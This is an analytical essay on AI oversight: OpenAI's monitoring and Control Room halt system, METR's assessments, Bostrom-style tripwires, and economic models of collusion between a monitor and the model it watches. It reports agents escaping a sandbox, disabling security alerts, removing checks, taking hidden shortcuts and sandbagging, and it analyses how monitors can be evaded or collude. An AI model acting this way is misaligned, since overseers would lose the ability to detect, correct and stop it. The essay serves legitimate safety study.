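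OpenAI tested the new safeguards by replaying a small set of the internal situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misconduct, and the company judged everything they missed to be of low severity. It therefore restored limited access, and by 20 July it had seen no serious circumvention in several weeks of renewed use.

The result is encouraging but hard to interpret. OpenAI gave no figures for the number of cases or the share caught, before or after. The model did not always repeat its earlier misconduct, because its behaviour varies and the reconstruction was imperfect. The test cases also came from the failures that had prompted the redesign, so they show less about how well the system would catch new kinds of misconduct. The company described the first version as deliberately conservative and said it was still tuning the system to interrupt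 people less. Without a false alarm rate, it is difficult to tell how much of the improvement came from the monitor recognising misconduct better and how much from it simply raising more alarms.

In August OpenAI announced a broader system with several stages. The first uses activation classifiers, small detectors that inspect the numbers inside a model, rather than the text it writes, at every token it produces. When they detect a possible problem, they pass the case to automated investigators, which get more sophisticated and use more computing power at each stage. The investigators check the agent's tool use, whatever reasoning is available and the full course of events for problems such as unauthorised access, data theft and attempts to defeat safeguards. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after the monitoring detects a concern, and the most serious alerts go straight to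 its safety, security and research teams.

A detector of this sort does not fit neatly among the three watchers. It has much of what makes a weak model trustworthy, because it is too simple to have plans of its own and does not follow arguments, so a clever excuse in the text cannot directly persuade it. However, it can only respond to patterns like those its makers prepared it for.

The arrangement lowers recall, because cases that the detectors miss never reach the investigators. For example, if the detectors pass on 95% of harmful activity and the investigators recognise 90% of the harmful activity they receive, the two stages together catch 0.95 × 0.90, or 85.5%. Making the detectors more sensitive raises that figure but also sends more harmless work to the expensive stages.

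OpenAI estimated that monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing power used to run the monitored models, though the figure varied widely between jobs. The company required monitoring for all reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and all tests that involved tools, for any model at least as capable as Sol. From 7 August, when it concluded that Astra might have critical hacking abilities, it extended the requirement to every use of Astra with tools. Before then, it had concentrated its monitoring on the training runs and internal uses it considered riskiest. Its willingness to use this much extra computing power suggests that it no longer thought selective coverage was enough.

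OpenAI did not publish a recall figure for this system either. The best public sign that it works is a single alert, raised within 15 minutes of a model reaching the internet on 20 September. The system detected a real incident under working conditions, but this cannot show how many other cases went unnoticed.

### METR's outside assessments

A company's own account of its monitors is hard to verify, so the views of outsiders with access to unpublished material carry some weight. METR provided the most detailed of these views in 2026.

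Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026. This included the raw reasoning that the models write before they answer. The companies also shared unpublished information about how they used and monitored AI. METR asked whether agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without any person's knowledge or permission. It sorted the evidence into means (what the agents could do), motive (whether they might try) and opportunity (whether the safeguards would let them succeed).

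METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity for a small rogue deployment, but not the means to make one that could withstand determined efforts to find and stop it. The reassuring part of that conclusion rests on the agents' limited ability. Monitoring would help by limiting their opportunity, but METR did not think the safeguards could rule out a small rogue deployment. It also expected rogue deployments to become substantially harder to stop within months.

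METR's reviews of Anthropic have taken the same position for a year. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) relied on the models' limited capabilities and described some of Anthropic's claims about monitoring as possibly overconfident. In March 2026 METR agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, but added that it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. Anthropic had also tested whether a model acting as a monitor would overlook misconduct by another instance of itself, and had seen nothing worrying. METR objected that models can probably recognise such tests as artificial.

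*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* notes that the company had raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's response in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and much less because of safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's case "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk if one arose. Because of examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

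This was a lightweight review. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, without the deeper access that METR has since obtained. Their doubts about the monitoring therefore rest on the company's description rather than on tests they ran, which limits the weight of both their criticism and their agreement.

Anthropic's position is closer to METR's than the harsh phrases suggest. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) first argues that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, which is also an argument from weakness. It then argues that severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, citing experience with earlier models, experiments with training processes designed to go wrong, an examination of how Anthropic trained the current models, and tests of their behaviour. After that it turns to safeguards, which Anthropic considers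 likely to prevent a catastrophe if the misalignment is already known or appears only in certain contexts, but only "somewhat likely" to do so if it is unknown and pervasive.

The difference between those two estimates makes sense because Anthropic uses Claude to check Claude. If a flaw in the model's values showed up in every context, the copy doing the monitoring would presumably have it too. Anthropic lists other ways it might be wrong, including that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. It also had Claude review the risk assessment and included that review in the report. IBTimes UK reported that Anthropic acknowledged in its October filing that its monitoring does not cover every deployment and may miss subtle misconduct. Anthropic and METR agree on the overall level of risk and on the importance of limited capabilities, but they disagree about how much the tests and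 the monitoring add.

That question becomes more pressing as the models improve. In its November 2026 *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought that Anthropic's mid-July models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automating AI research. If METR is right, the argument cannot rely on limited capability for much longer.

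METR is itself a watcher, and it openly describes the limits of its independence. The companies in the Frontier Risk Report could not veto publication, but they could withdraw silently before approving the use of their information, and they could redact details. METR depends on good relations with them and admits that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor central to its assessment. Anthropic did hold a veto over the October review, but it removed nothing and METR changed none of its conclusions. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that critics question whether an organisation in this position can act as a check on Anthropic. Anthropic has said that it is giving six METR staff members access to its premises and researchers much like an employee's. This should help them understand the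 work they are judging, but their access still depends on Anthropic's policy.

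## Tripwires: what raises the alarm and what happens next

In Bostrom's 2014 scheme, the machine is switched off when a monitor finds a problem. Companies in 2026 seldom do this, partly because most of their alarms are false.

### Bostrom's tests of behaviour, ability and content

A behavioural tripwire is a network of detectors around a boxed AI that picks up any attempt to break out, such as by radio communication. An ability tripwire regularly tests what the AI can do and goes off if the AI shows a new ability, improves unusually fast or comes close to a set level. A content tripwire watches the AI's internal processing for suspicious changes, for instance in how it represents its final goals. When a tripwire goes off, the developers shut the project down and, in Danaher's summary for the IEET, destroy it.

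Bostrom allows for tests that the AI does not know about, and secrecy matters more for some tests than for others. Designers might fit a fake network port that leads nowhere and cuts the power when anything tries to use it, but an AI that knows about the port will leave it alone, whatever its intentions. A high score on an ability test is more reliable than a low one, because an AI can hide a skill but cannot show one it lacks. A content test depends least on the AI's cooperation, but the developers have to know what a change of goals looks like inside the AI.

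Bostrom doubted that tripwires would contain a superintelligence. He also worried that developers, impatient with repeated interruptions, might make a token change that stops the alarm from going off and then switch the system back on. The tripwire would then add no safety, even if it had worked perfectly.

### Capability thresholds as tests of ability

AI companies now run similar ability tests. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks three areas (biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement) and sets two levels in each, High and Critical. The company must have safeguards ready before it releases a model at the High level. At the Critical level, it also needs them during development, and it commits to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet the Critical standard.

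In cybersecurity, a model is at the Critical level if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal. The Critical level for self-improvement is partly about speed, like Bostrom's test for unusually fast improvement. One sign is that a model produces a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, and keeps up that pace for several months.

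These thresholds are less automatic than a tripwire because test scores only indicate that a model may have reached one. An internal Safety Advisory Group weighs the evidence and makes a recommendation, which OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. The developers whose impatience worried Bostrom therefore help decide whether a model has reached a threshold.

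OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, reports that the company had decided the day before that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, after several days of internal tests and advice from experts. It had placed earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, at High. OpenAI was sensible not to wait for proof that Astra had reached Critical, because it is easier to show that a model has an ability than to show that it lacks one.

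Besides widening its monitoring, OpenAI paused internal work with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), it also planned to slow the model's development until it had the right safeguards. On 18 August OpenAI disclosed that it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and that its largest planned training run was still on hold. It restarted that run on 28 August under new safety and security requirements. The company cited both the Hugging Face incident and the Astra result as reasons for these pauses, so they don't show what the threshold alone would have achieved.

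Bostrom's shutdown would have ended the project, but OpenAI went on to release Astra, and a version of its monitoring now covers customers who use the model with tools. The framework permits this because the halt at the threshold lasts only until the company has specified adequate safeguards. How strict that requirement is depends on a standard the company writes for itself.

A model could also do badly on a test on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Under the framework, testers can either look for ways to draw out the model's full ability or assume that it is more capable than its score suggests. Google faces the same difficulty. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, a commentary on Google's safety documents of October 2026, Mowshowitz noted that the company could not rule out that the model had reached several of its own thresholds. The model was also much more aware of being tested than its predecessor,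 and the evidence was mixed on whether this affected the results.

As models improve, it gets harder to hide from them that they are being tested. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* explains that an environment one generation of models took for real may look artificial to the next, because newer models are better at noticing inconsistent data or obstacles that seem too convenient. But in one of OpenAI's studies, models that often reasoned about being tested surprisingly respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. A model might, for example, treat a warning in a test as part of a puzzle it is supposed to solve. So a model that recognises a tripwire will not always avoid it, and a test can make a model's conduct look worse than it is in real use, as well as better.

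### When nearly every alarm is false

Monitors test behaviour and content. They read an agent's commands and written reasoning. OpenAI's activation classifiers, which inspect the numbers inside a model, come close to the content tripwire that Bostrom imagined. A tripwire is either triggered or not, but a monitor produces a score, so somebody has to choose the score that triggers a response.

A monitored model can interfere with the alarm, as Bostrom feared, even if it isn't scheming. OpenAI disclosed a case in which a user told an agent not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. The agent interpreted this as including notifications from the monitoring system and disabled security alerts.

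At the invented company whose agents produce 100,000 exchanges a week, three of them harmful, the monitor raises about 1,000 false alarms a week and 2.7 true ones. The odds that a flagged exchange is harmful are

odds before the alarm × (recall / false alarm rate) = (3 / 99,997) × (0.90 / 0.01) ≈ 0.0027,

or roughly one real alarm in 370. The monitor has done useful work, because a flagged exchange is about 90 times as likely to be harmful as one picked at random. But harm is so rare to begin with that the alarm is still almost certainly false.

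If the company shut everything down at each alarm and took half an hour to check it, a week's work would cause about 500 hours of stoppages, but a week has only 168 hours. Stopping only the exchange that raised the alarm would be far less disruptive, since it would interrupt only 1% of harmless exchanges. But agents often work through long jobs. If false alarms occur independently, a job of 200 harmless exchanges has a 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%, chance of being stopped at least once. Staff would soon learn to restart stopped jobs without checking them.

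A better monitor would help, but for half the alarms to be real at the same recall, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.0027%, or one harmless exchange in 37,000.

Companies therefore use triage, which means sorting the alarms by urgency before acting on them. If a more careful model rereads the flagged exchanges, and it too catches 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones, about 2.4 harmful exchanges and ten harmless ones remain each week. One alarm in five is then real, and there are few enough alarms that the company can stop the job every time. However, overall recall falls from 90% to 81%. These figures assume that the two models make unrelated mistakes. If the careful model tends to wrongly flag the same harmless exchanges as the first, many more than ten false alarms will remain.

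Some alarms can stop a training job without anyone reviewing them first. OpenAI has cut its frontier training off from the internet, and a job now stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). This is a tripwire in the 2014 sense. It is practical because a model in a sealed environment has hardly any innocent reason to be online, so false alarms should be rare. Isolation makes the alarm more reliable, and a company that gave its training jobs ordinary internet access could not use the same rule.

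### From the alarm to the halt

In August, OpenAI set a 30-minute time limit for the most serious alerts, those that point to a likely breach of a critical security boundary. Staff who receive such an alert are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish conclusively within that time that the alert is false.

The response to the breach of 20 September took much longer. The alert came promptly, but the run did not stop automatically, although OpenAI had expected it to. According to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*, this led to confusion about whether the run should have stopped, and staff shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later. That is about five times as long as the August rule allows for a critical alert.

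On 9 November OpenAI announced Control Room, a central system for stopping research jobs. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes how it works. Each job gets an identification number when it starts. Whenever the job needs output from a model, it sends that number to the inference engine, the software that runs the model, and the engine checks with Control Room that the job may continue. To stop a job, a monitoring system sends its number to Control Room, and the engines then reject every further request from that job.

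The halt takes up to 35 seconds because the engines briefly store recent permissions to handle the volume of requests. OpenAI is trying to reduce the delay to zero. At an assumed speed of 100 tokens a second, a model could write 3,500 tokens before it stopped, enough for many commands.

OpenAI put the control in the inference engines because researchers constantly write and change the code for individual jobs, and some of that code will be faulty. Stopping a job therefore does not depend on its code, because the engines stop sending it output. If Control Room fails or someone disables it, the engines reject all requests until it is working again. Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos* adds that OpenAI continually searches its systems for engines started without the control.

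Diario TI also points out that the 35 seconds run from the order to stop, not from when a monitor or a person notices a problem. In September, detection took up to 15 minutes and the decision about 150, so a faster halt would have made little difference unless the order had also come sooner. Control Room may speed up the order, because the monitoring system can send it without waiting for a person if the alert is serious enough.

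False alarms still limit what OpenAI can do about less clear-cut alerts. Its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes the monitoring as of the end of October. As Diario TI reported, only alerts from frontier training could page staff at any hour. Alerts from most other work paged them during working hours, and paging was switched off for employees' own use of Codex. OpenAI was still building a safeguard that would pause the activity automatically if nobody dismissed a critical alert within 30 minutes. Until that safeguard works, the 30-minute rule depends on somebody answering the page and being willing to stop a costly run.

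An early alarm can be very valuable. When OpenAI ran its new monitors on the agents' recorded behaviour from the Hugging Face incident, the monitors raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents first left the sandbox, and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI was reconstructing a case it already knew, so the result is weak evidence of how the monitors would perform on unfamiliar ones. The monitors for misconduct were not switched on during the original test.

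### Carrying on after an alarm

Bostrom worried that developers would make a token change to keep an alarm quiet. With models that learn by trial and reward, even sincere developers can silence an alarm without fixing the fault. If they adjust the training and rerun it until the alarm stops, they will stop whether the fault is gone or just no longer shows.

Yudkowsky argued in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that training a system against a detector of bad thoughts partly produces better thoughts and partly produces bad ones that are harder to detect. In his view, the problem is how the systems are built. A method that has produced one machine with dangerous aims will probably produce others, and developers who do not understand why the first went wrong cannot tell whether they have fixed the problem. Stopping one run would therefore not be enough. In a 2023 *Time* article, he called for an indefinite,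 worldwide halt to large training runs.

Some invented figures show how the danger can build up. Suppose each attempt at a repair removes the fault 80% of the time, hides it 10% of the time and leaves it visible 10% of the time, and the developers try again whenever the alarm still sounds. On average, one fault in nine ends up hidden (0.1 / 0.9) and the rest are removed. Most repairs work, so the developers have good reason to feel encouraged. But after ten different faults, the chance that at least one remains hidden is 1 − (8/9)¹⁰, or about 69%.

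The real proportions are unknown and depend on the kind of repair. Google came across a particularly bad kind by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run that mistakenly applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. The shortcuts the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%, so the fall did not mean that it took fewer. Anyone watching only the reasoning would have thought the penalty was working well.

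This is direct evidence for the mechanism behind Yudkowsky's objection, though it comes from one run and concerns shortcuts rather than sabotage. It also suggests keeping the alarm out of training as a precaution. Google cites the case to explain why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. According to Diario TI, OpenAI follows a similar policy. When a training episode sets off its monitors, the company neither changes the reward nor removes the episode.

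This policy reinforces misconduct that earned a high reward, because the episode stays in place. The developers then have to find out why the task rewarded misconduct and change that. OpenAI is also improving its reward models, the programs that grade a model's conduct during training, so that they discourage unsafe behaviour. A model might learn to satisfy those graders superficially too, but the monitor remains a separate check.

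Some selection still remains, because OpenAI uses the alarms to help decide whether to continue, change or pause a run. This puts much less pressure on the model than a penalty would. A choice among three options carries at most log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits, and people make such choices only occasionally, whereas a penalty built into the training acts on a huge number of episodes. Keeping the monitor out of the reward therefore removes most of the pressure to hide. It does not help if a model works out that it is being watched, and OpenAI acknowledges that Astra and other advanced models have gained more control over what their reasoning reveals. Mowshowitz noted that Google's model could often evade monitors of its reasoning when it had a motive to, although this made it worse at hard tasks.

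The main reply to Yudkowsky is that developers also learn from alarms what to repair. When OpenAI took its long-running model offline in the summer of 2026, the model had failed in ways that none of the company's pre-deployment tests had covered. OpenAI turned those failures into new tests before it restored access. If it had abandoned the model at the first alarm, it would have avoided further trouble from that model but learned less about a weakness that the next model might share.

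The lessons developers draw from an alarm are most useful when they check the repair with something other than that alarm. OpenAI gives AI agents a lot of computing power to search for misconduct. The agents change the task, observe the model's response and try again. They have found models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress and inventing replacements for lost records. Such a search has some chance of exposing a model that has learned to behave only in the situations covered by the repair. In the invented example, if a separate search found half of the hidden faults and the developers truly repaired those, the chance of a hidden fault after ten repairs would fall from 69% to about 44%.

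Mowshowitz accepts that developing a system step by step can work if developers use each failure to find the underlying problem. If they only patch the latest symptom, he thinks they are sitting on "a time bomb". Outsiders can't easily tell which a company is doing, because both leave fewer visible failures. One sign of patching would be that the same kind of misconduct keeps returning in new settings.

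OpenAI has at least been more patient than Bostrom feared. It paused work in July, August and September, and in November it reported that it had held back another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, when it needed more time to meet its safety standards. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September, proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Its guidelines for that documentation include how to investigate misconduct. These measures all govern how the work continues, whereas Yudkowsky proposes stopping it.

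The disagreement depends largely on what a hidden fault could do. A company can reasonably carry on with some faults still hidden if people can repair the damage. But if the next hidden fault could cause an irreversible catastrophe, a 44% chance of having one is far too high, and so is a much smaller chance.

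## Collusion between a monitor and the model it watches

An alarm also fails if the monitor that should raise it colludes with the model it watches. Bostrom touched on this problem in 2014, when he considered an oracle that shapes its answers to serve a hidden agenda. He suggested building several oracles with slightly different code and information, and using a simple program to pass their answers on to people only if the answers all agreed. He expected this to reduce the danger only slightly.

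The comparison program has no aims, so the oracles cannot collude with it. They can get a false answer past it only if they all give the same one. If three dishonest oracles each pick a wrong compound at random from a list of 1,000, the chance that all three match is about one in a million. But a yes-or-no question has only one false answer, so three oracles that all lie will always agree. Oracles that differ only slightly may also have similar goals, which would give them a reason to favour the same wrong compound.

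The scheme needs questions with a single right answer. Two honest programmers given the same assignment will write different programs, so a mismatch isn't evidence that either is dishonest. *From Superinelligence*, a reader's notes on the book, lists another use for untrustworthy oracles, which is to ask them for answers that are hard to find but easy for people to check. Much of the work that companies now give to agents has no single right answer and isn't easy to check. Untrusted monitoring therefore has another model judge the work instead of repeating it, but that model, unlike a program that compares answers, can take part in the deception.

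### The price of a supervisor's silence

Jean Tirole's *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1986) introduced economists' standard model of corruptible supervisors, which adds a supervisor to the principal–agent problem. The principal employs the agent to do a job and the supervisor to find out something the agent would rather hide. The supervisor and the agent can agree on what to tell the principal, and the agent can pay the supervisor to go along.

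Tirole's original model assumed that a side payment reaches the supervisor in full. *Monitoring and Collusion with “Soft” Information* (Baliga, 1999) uses a version that Tirole published in 1992, in which part of the payment can be wasted, and this waste matters a great deal.

A ministry wants a bridge that is worth 700 to it. The builder's costs are either 400 or 500, with equal probability, and only the builder knows which. If the ministry offers 400, it gets the bridge only half the time, for an average gain of 150. If it offers 500, it always gets the bridge and gains 200. So it offers 500, and a builder with low costs keeps an extra 100.

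If the inspector finds proof that the builder's costs are low, the ministry can pay the builder just 400. The builder would pay the inspector up to 100 to hide that proof. But a secret payment loses some of its value, because the money may have to pass through a middleman or take the form of a favour that the inspector values at less than it cost. If 40% is lost, a bribe of 100 is worth only 60 to the inspector, so the ministry can outbid the builder by paying more than 60 for the proof.

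In general, if silence is worth *G* to the agent and a share *k* of any side payment survives the transfer, the supervisor's reward *R* for reporting must satisfy

*R* > *kG*.

If the reward is 61, the ministry spends 461 on the bridge instead of 500 whenever the inspector produces proof. If the inspector finds proof for 80% of low-cost builders, the ministry saves 0.5 × 0.8 × 39, or about 16 per bridge on average.

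If nothing is lost in the transfer, the reward has to exceed 100. The ministry then spends at least as much on the inspector as it saves on the builder, and would do just as well without an inspector. In this version of the model, supervision is worthwhile only because bribes lose some of their value in the transfer.

### Evidence that a supervisor can hide or invent

So far the inspector can hide evidence but cannot forge it. Economists call such evidence hard. Nobody can verify soft evidence, so an inspector can invent it as well as hide it.

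Baliga takes an example from Melville Dalton's 1959 study of managers at an industrial plant. The plant's chemists were supposed to test the solution in a series of vats at regular times every day. Their records showed ideal values at every point, but the solution was about three times as strong as it should have been, about ten degrees too hot, and flowing at twice the proper rate. The chemists had made up the values and written them in with a pencil, a practice the staff called "graphite analysis".

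The ministry's scheme fails when evidence is soft, because an inspector who has found nothing can claim to have proof and will collect 61 whenever the builder has low costs and goes ahead with the work. Baliga shows that the principal can fix this by asking the supervisor and the agent for separate reports, provided that both know what the supervisor found. If the reports differ, neither gets paid. If both report proof of low costs, the builder gets 400 and the inspector 61. If both report no proof, the builder gets 500 and the inspector nothing.

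The builder and the inspector could still collude, but it would not be profitable. When there is proof, the builder gains 100 by hiding it but must pay the inspector enough to replace the honest reward of 61. Because 40% of any bribe is lost in transfer, the builder would have to pay about 102. When there is no proof, the inspector would gain 61 if both claimed that there was, but the builder would lose 100, which is more than the inspector could repay. Baliga finds that the principal does as well with soft evidence as with hard evidence.

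A monitor's suspicion score is weak evidence because the number alone doesn't show what the monitor noticed. A disloyal monitor can therefore hide harm, and it can also use up reviewers' time by giving harmless outputs high scores. A quotation from the worker's log is stronger evidence, as long as neither model can alter the log. Developers can limit invented alarms by requiring the monitor to identify the action it flagged, but this doesn't prevent it from withholding alarms.

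In *Collusion in Hierarchical Agency*, Fred Kofman and Jacques Lawarrée (1993) gave the principal a choice of two auditors: an internal one who is well informed but may collude with the manager, and an external one who knows less but will not collude. The external auditor's visits can keep the internal one honest even if the external auditor is worse at auditing. Suppose the ministry sends an external auditor to one in ten of the projects where the inspector reported nothing. The auditor uncovers half of the suppressed proofs, and a corrupt inspector who is caught pays a fine of 400. Taking the bribe now carries an expected fine of 0.1 × 0.5 × 400 = 20, so a reward of just over 40 is enough.

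The inside auditor resembles an untrusted monitor, and the outside auditor resembles a trusted one. A company uses the equivalent of both when it has a trusted model or a person recheck a random sample of an untrusted monitor's verdicts, but it has no obvious way to impose the fine.

### What a model gains by staying silent

Models are not paid, and the closest thing to a reward is training, in which developers give a monitor cases with known answers and reinforce correct reports. This may make the model more inclined to report, but it does not reward the model for reporting a particular case after training, when its weights are fixed. Developers can retire a monitor that they catch lying, but this works as a threat only if the model cares about staying in service, and developers would prefer that it not care very much.

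The bribe causes a deeper problem, because two models with the same aims don't need one. Tirole's supervisor has no interest in the agent's success except for the money. Suppose instead that the inspector is the builder's brother, and values every unit of the builder's gain at *λ* units of his own. He then gains *λG* from silence even if no money changes hands, and the condition becomes

*R* > *kG* or *λG*, whichever is larger.

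If *λ* is 0.8, the ministry has to pay more than 80 for the proof. If the inspector values the builder's gain exactly as his own, it has to pay more than 100, at which point he is no longer worth employing. Two copies of a model that both want the same harmful outcome are like the builder and this second inspector. Neither copy has to transfer anything to the other, so nothing is lost, and a company has no reward to offer that compares with the outcome they want.

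However, copies of a model can behave differently despite having the same weights, because their contexts differ. A worker may misbehave because of something in its own context, such as a misleading document or a long, unsuccessful attempt at a task. A fresh copy that monitors the worker by reading the record has not had the same experience and may not help hide the misbehavior. The concern that a copy will side with the worker applies if the misbehavior comes from aims that the model has in every context.

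The economic model still helps identify what developers can change. They can do little about the reward, so they have to work on the other side of the inequality, by choosing a monitor that gains little from the worker's success or by making it hard for the two to cooperate.

### Drexler's conditions

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for early work on nanotechnology, listed such measures in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He repeated the list with new comments in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025), where he also recalls that Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, urged him around 1990 to publish the basic idea. Drexler argued that collusion depends on circumstances, and that designers control most of them. He was answering people who assumed that several superintelligent systems would collude and act as one.

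Drexler lists six conditions that hinder collusion and six opposite ones that help it. The table applies the hindering conditions to one worker and one monitor.

| Condition that hinders collusion | The monitor is a copy of the worker | The monitor is a different model |
|---|---|---|
| Many parties have to join in | Only two, which may in effect make a single decision | Only two |
| One defector is enough to spoil it | Yes, if people act on the monitor's report | Yes, if people act on the monitor's report |
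| The parties differ in history and aims | No, they have the same weights | Partly, though both learned from much the same human writing |
| Information flows only through narrow channels | The monitor has to read the worker's output, and a copy may need few hints | The monitor has to read the worker's output, but may not take a hint |
| Each party decides once and sees little of what the others do | Yes, if the monitor starts afresh with every case | Yes, if the monitor starts afresh with every case |
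| The parties lack shared knowledge of their situation | Hardly, since each can guess what the other knows | More so, unless both have read about the monitoring |

A monitor that is a copy of the model it watches carries the highest risk of collusion from similarity and shared knowledge. Using a different model reduces both, but collusion still requires only two parties. Adding monitors helps only if each might independently report the collusion. If five monitors each have a 70% chance of staying silent, independently of the others, all five stay silent 17% of the time, whereas five copies that always make the same decision all stay silent 70% of the time.

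Drexler thinks the conditions that help prevent collusion take little extra effort to create, because engineers have other reasons to want them. Competing systems produce better proposals than a single system, and varied critics find more mistakes. Giving each component only the information it needs makes the whole system easier to manage. In the 2025 version, he describes an organisation that meets these conditions. Competing models propose plans, and people choose a plan with advice from other models that compete to find problems. Specialised agents then carry out the plan in steps, while separate systems track the budget and milestones and report to people.

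His conditions suit systems that answer isolated questions better than they suit the agents of 2026. An agent on a long job makes thousands of decisions, sees their results and often keeps notes. It may also learn from those results whether the monitor objected. A monitor can still start afresh each time, so it can meet the single-decision condition even though the agent does not.

When Drexler republished his argument in 2022, one critic objected that copies might have no reason to betray each other. Drexler agreed that copies need careful handling and that, for some purposes, designers should count any number of them as a single source of information. But he pointed out that plans for making one system trustworthy already require people to rely on a single source. He also suggested limits that could work even on copies. If copies cannot communicate, they cannot agree on anything that depends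 on new information. Without a shared clock, they have trouble timing their actions. Testers can also return a model to a saved state and run it again under altered conditions as many times as they like, so a deceptive model has to avoid exposure in every run.

### The dispute with Yudkowsky

Yudkowsky replied to Drexler in the same discussion that he thought it presumptuous to expect people to make twenty far more intelligent systems betray one another if the systems would all do better by cooperating. He argued that the systems would understand the arrangement at least as well as its designers. They might find an unforeseen way to cooperate, or simply predict one another well enough to cooperate without a clever scheme.

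Yudkowsky argued that the systems do not need to share goals to collude, because they can gain from a deal as long as their goals are not exact opposites. In his view, people cannot join that deal because they cannot predict the systems well enough for their promises to be part of it. If people understood the systems that well, he added, they could bargain with a single one and would not need the others.

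A participant in the discussion objected that two ambitious systems are rivals, since only one can end up in control. But rivals can still prefer a gamble between themselves to a certain loss. In an invented example, two systems each value control of the future at 1 and would settle who gets it by tossing a coin. Their plan to get past people succeeds with probability *p*, so silence is worth *p*/2 to the monitor. If it reports the plan, people keep it in service, which it values at *r*. It gains by reporting only if

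*r* > *p*/2.

If staying in service is worth 0.1, the monitor should report the plan when it has less than a 20% chance of success. A weak pair of systems would be below that threshold, and a pair that is almost certain to succeed would be far above it.

In line with this reasoning, Yudkowsky conceded that he could well believe developers might get relatively weak systems, built with current methods, not to cooperate with each other. He then asked how anyone would use those systems to stop much stronger ones from destroying the world six months later.

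Drexler agreed that this was the key question. He answered that systems Yudkowsky would call weak could still be excellent at limited tasks such as engineering design, strategic planning and testing defences by simulated attack. People could use them to build up physical defences in advance, and to control the resources available to later, stronger systems. Those systems could then make any plan, but would have limited means to carry it out.

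On the main point, Drexler thought that Yudkowsky had appealed to what very intelligent entities would do without giving an argument. Drexler claims that some arrangements of systems resist collusion, so an example of one that fails does not refute him. His logic is sound, but it does not show that the arrangement a company has already picked will resist collusion. A model monitored by a copy of itself lacks the diversity that much of Drexler's case depends on.

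Yudkowsky also objected to having AIs spy on one another, because such AIs have to think about minds, conflict and deception. He would rather build a system that thinks only about one narrow technical problem, with an alarm that goes off if it starts to think about minds. That alarm would be a content tripwire in Bostrom's sense, but it wouldn't work on a monitor, because working out whether another model is deceiving people requires the kind of reasoning that would set it off.

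### Anthropic's search for collusion

The argument about superintelligence does not show whether current models would hide each other's misbehavior. Anthropic addressed this question in its April 2026 assessment of Claude Mythos Preview. Claude models had served as graders, monitors and scorers throughout the new model's training and testing, so they could in principle have helped it hide signs of harmful goals, though Anthropic considered this unlikely.

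Its main evidence came from reading transcripts by hand. Researchers spent tens of hours on the most important settings, including reinforcement learning monitoring and the scoring of an automated test of the model's behaviour. They chose a substantial minority of the transcripts at random, by searching for specific text, or by other methods that did not depend on a model's scores. A colluding monitor would give the worst transcripts reassuring scores, so reviewers who read only the transcripts with alarming scores would never see them. The researchers found few important cases that the scoring systems had missed, and no sign that any model had deliberately tampered with scores.

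The review works like the outside auditor's visits. It is strong evidence against frequent collusion but much weaker evidence against rare collusion. If one transcript in 1,000 contained serious misconduct, a random sample of 100 would have about a 90% chance of containing none, which would leave no cover-up for the reviewers to find. Text searches help because they can find likely misconduct without using a model, but only if the researchers know what to search for.

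As it had with Opus 4.6, Anthropic tested whether Mythos Preview would overlook bad behaviour by another instance of itself, and again saw nothing concerning. It acknowledged that the samples were small, that a model had written the scenarios, and that they were probably not very realistic. It also relied largely on Claude Opus 4.6 to grade the results. This was better than having Mythos Preview grade itself, but a Claude model was still judging whether another Claude model had covered for a copy of itself.

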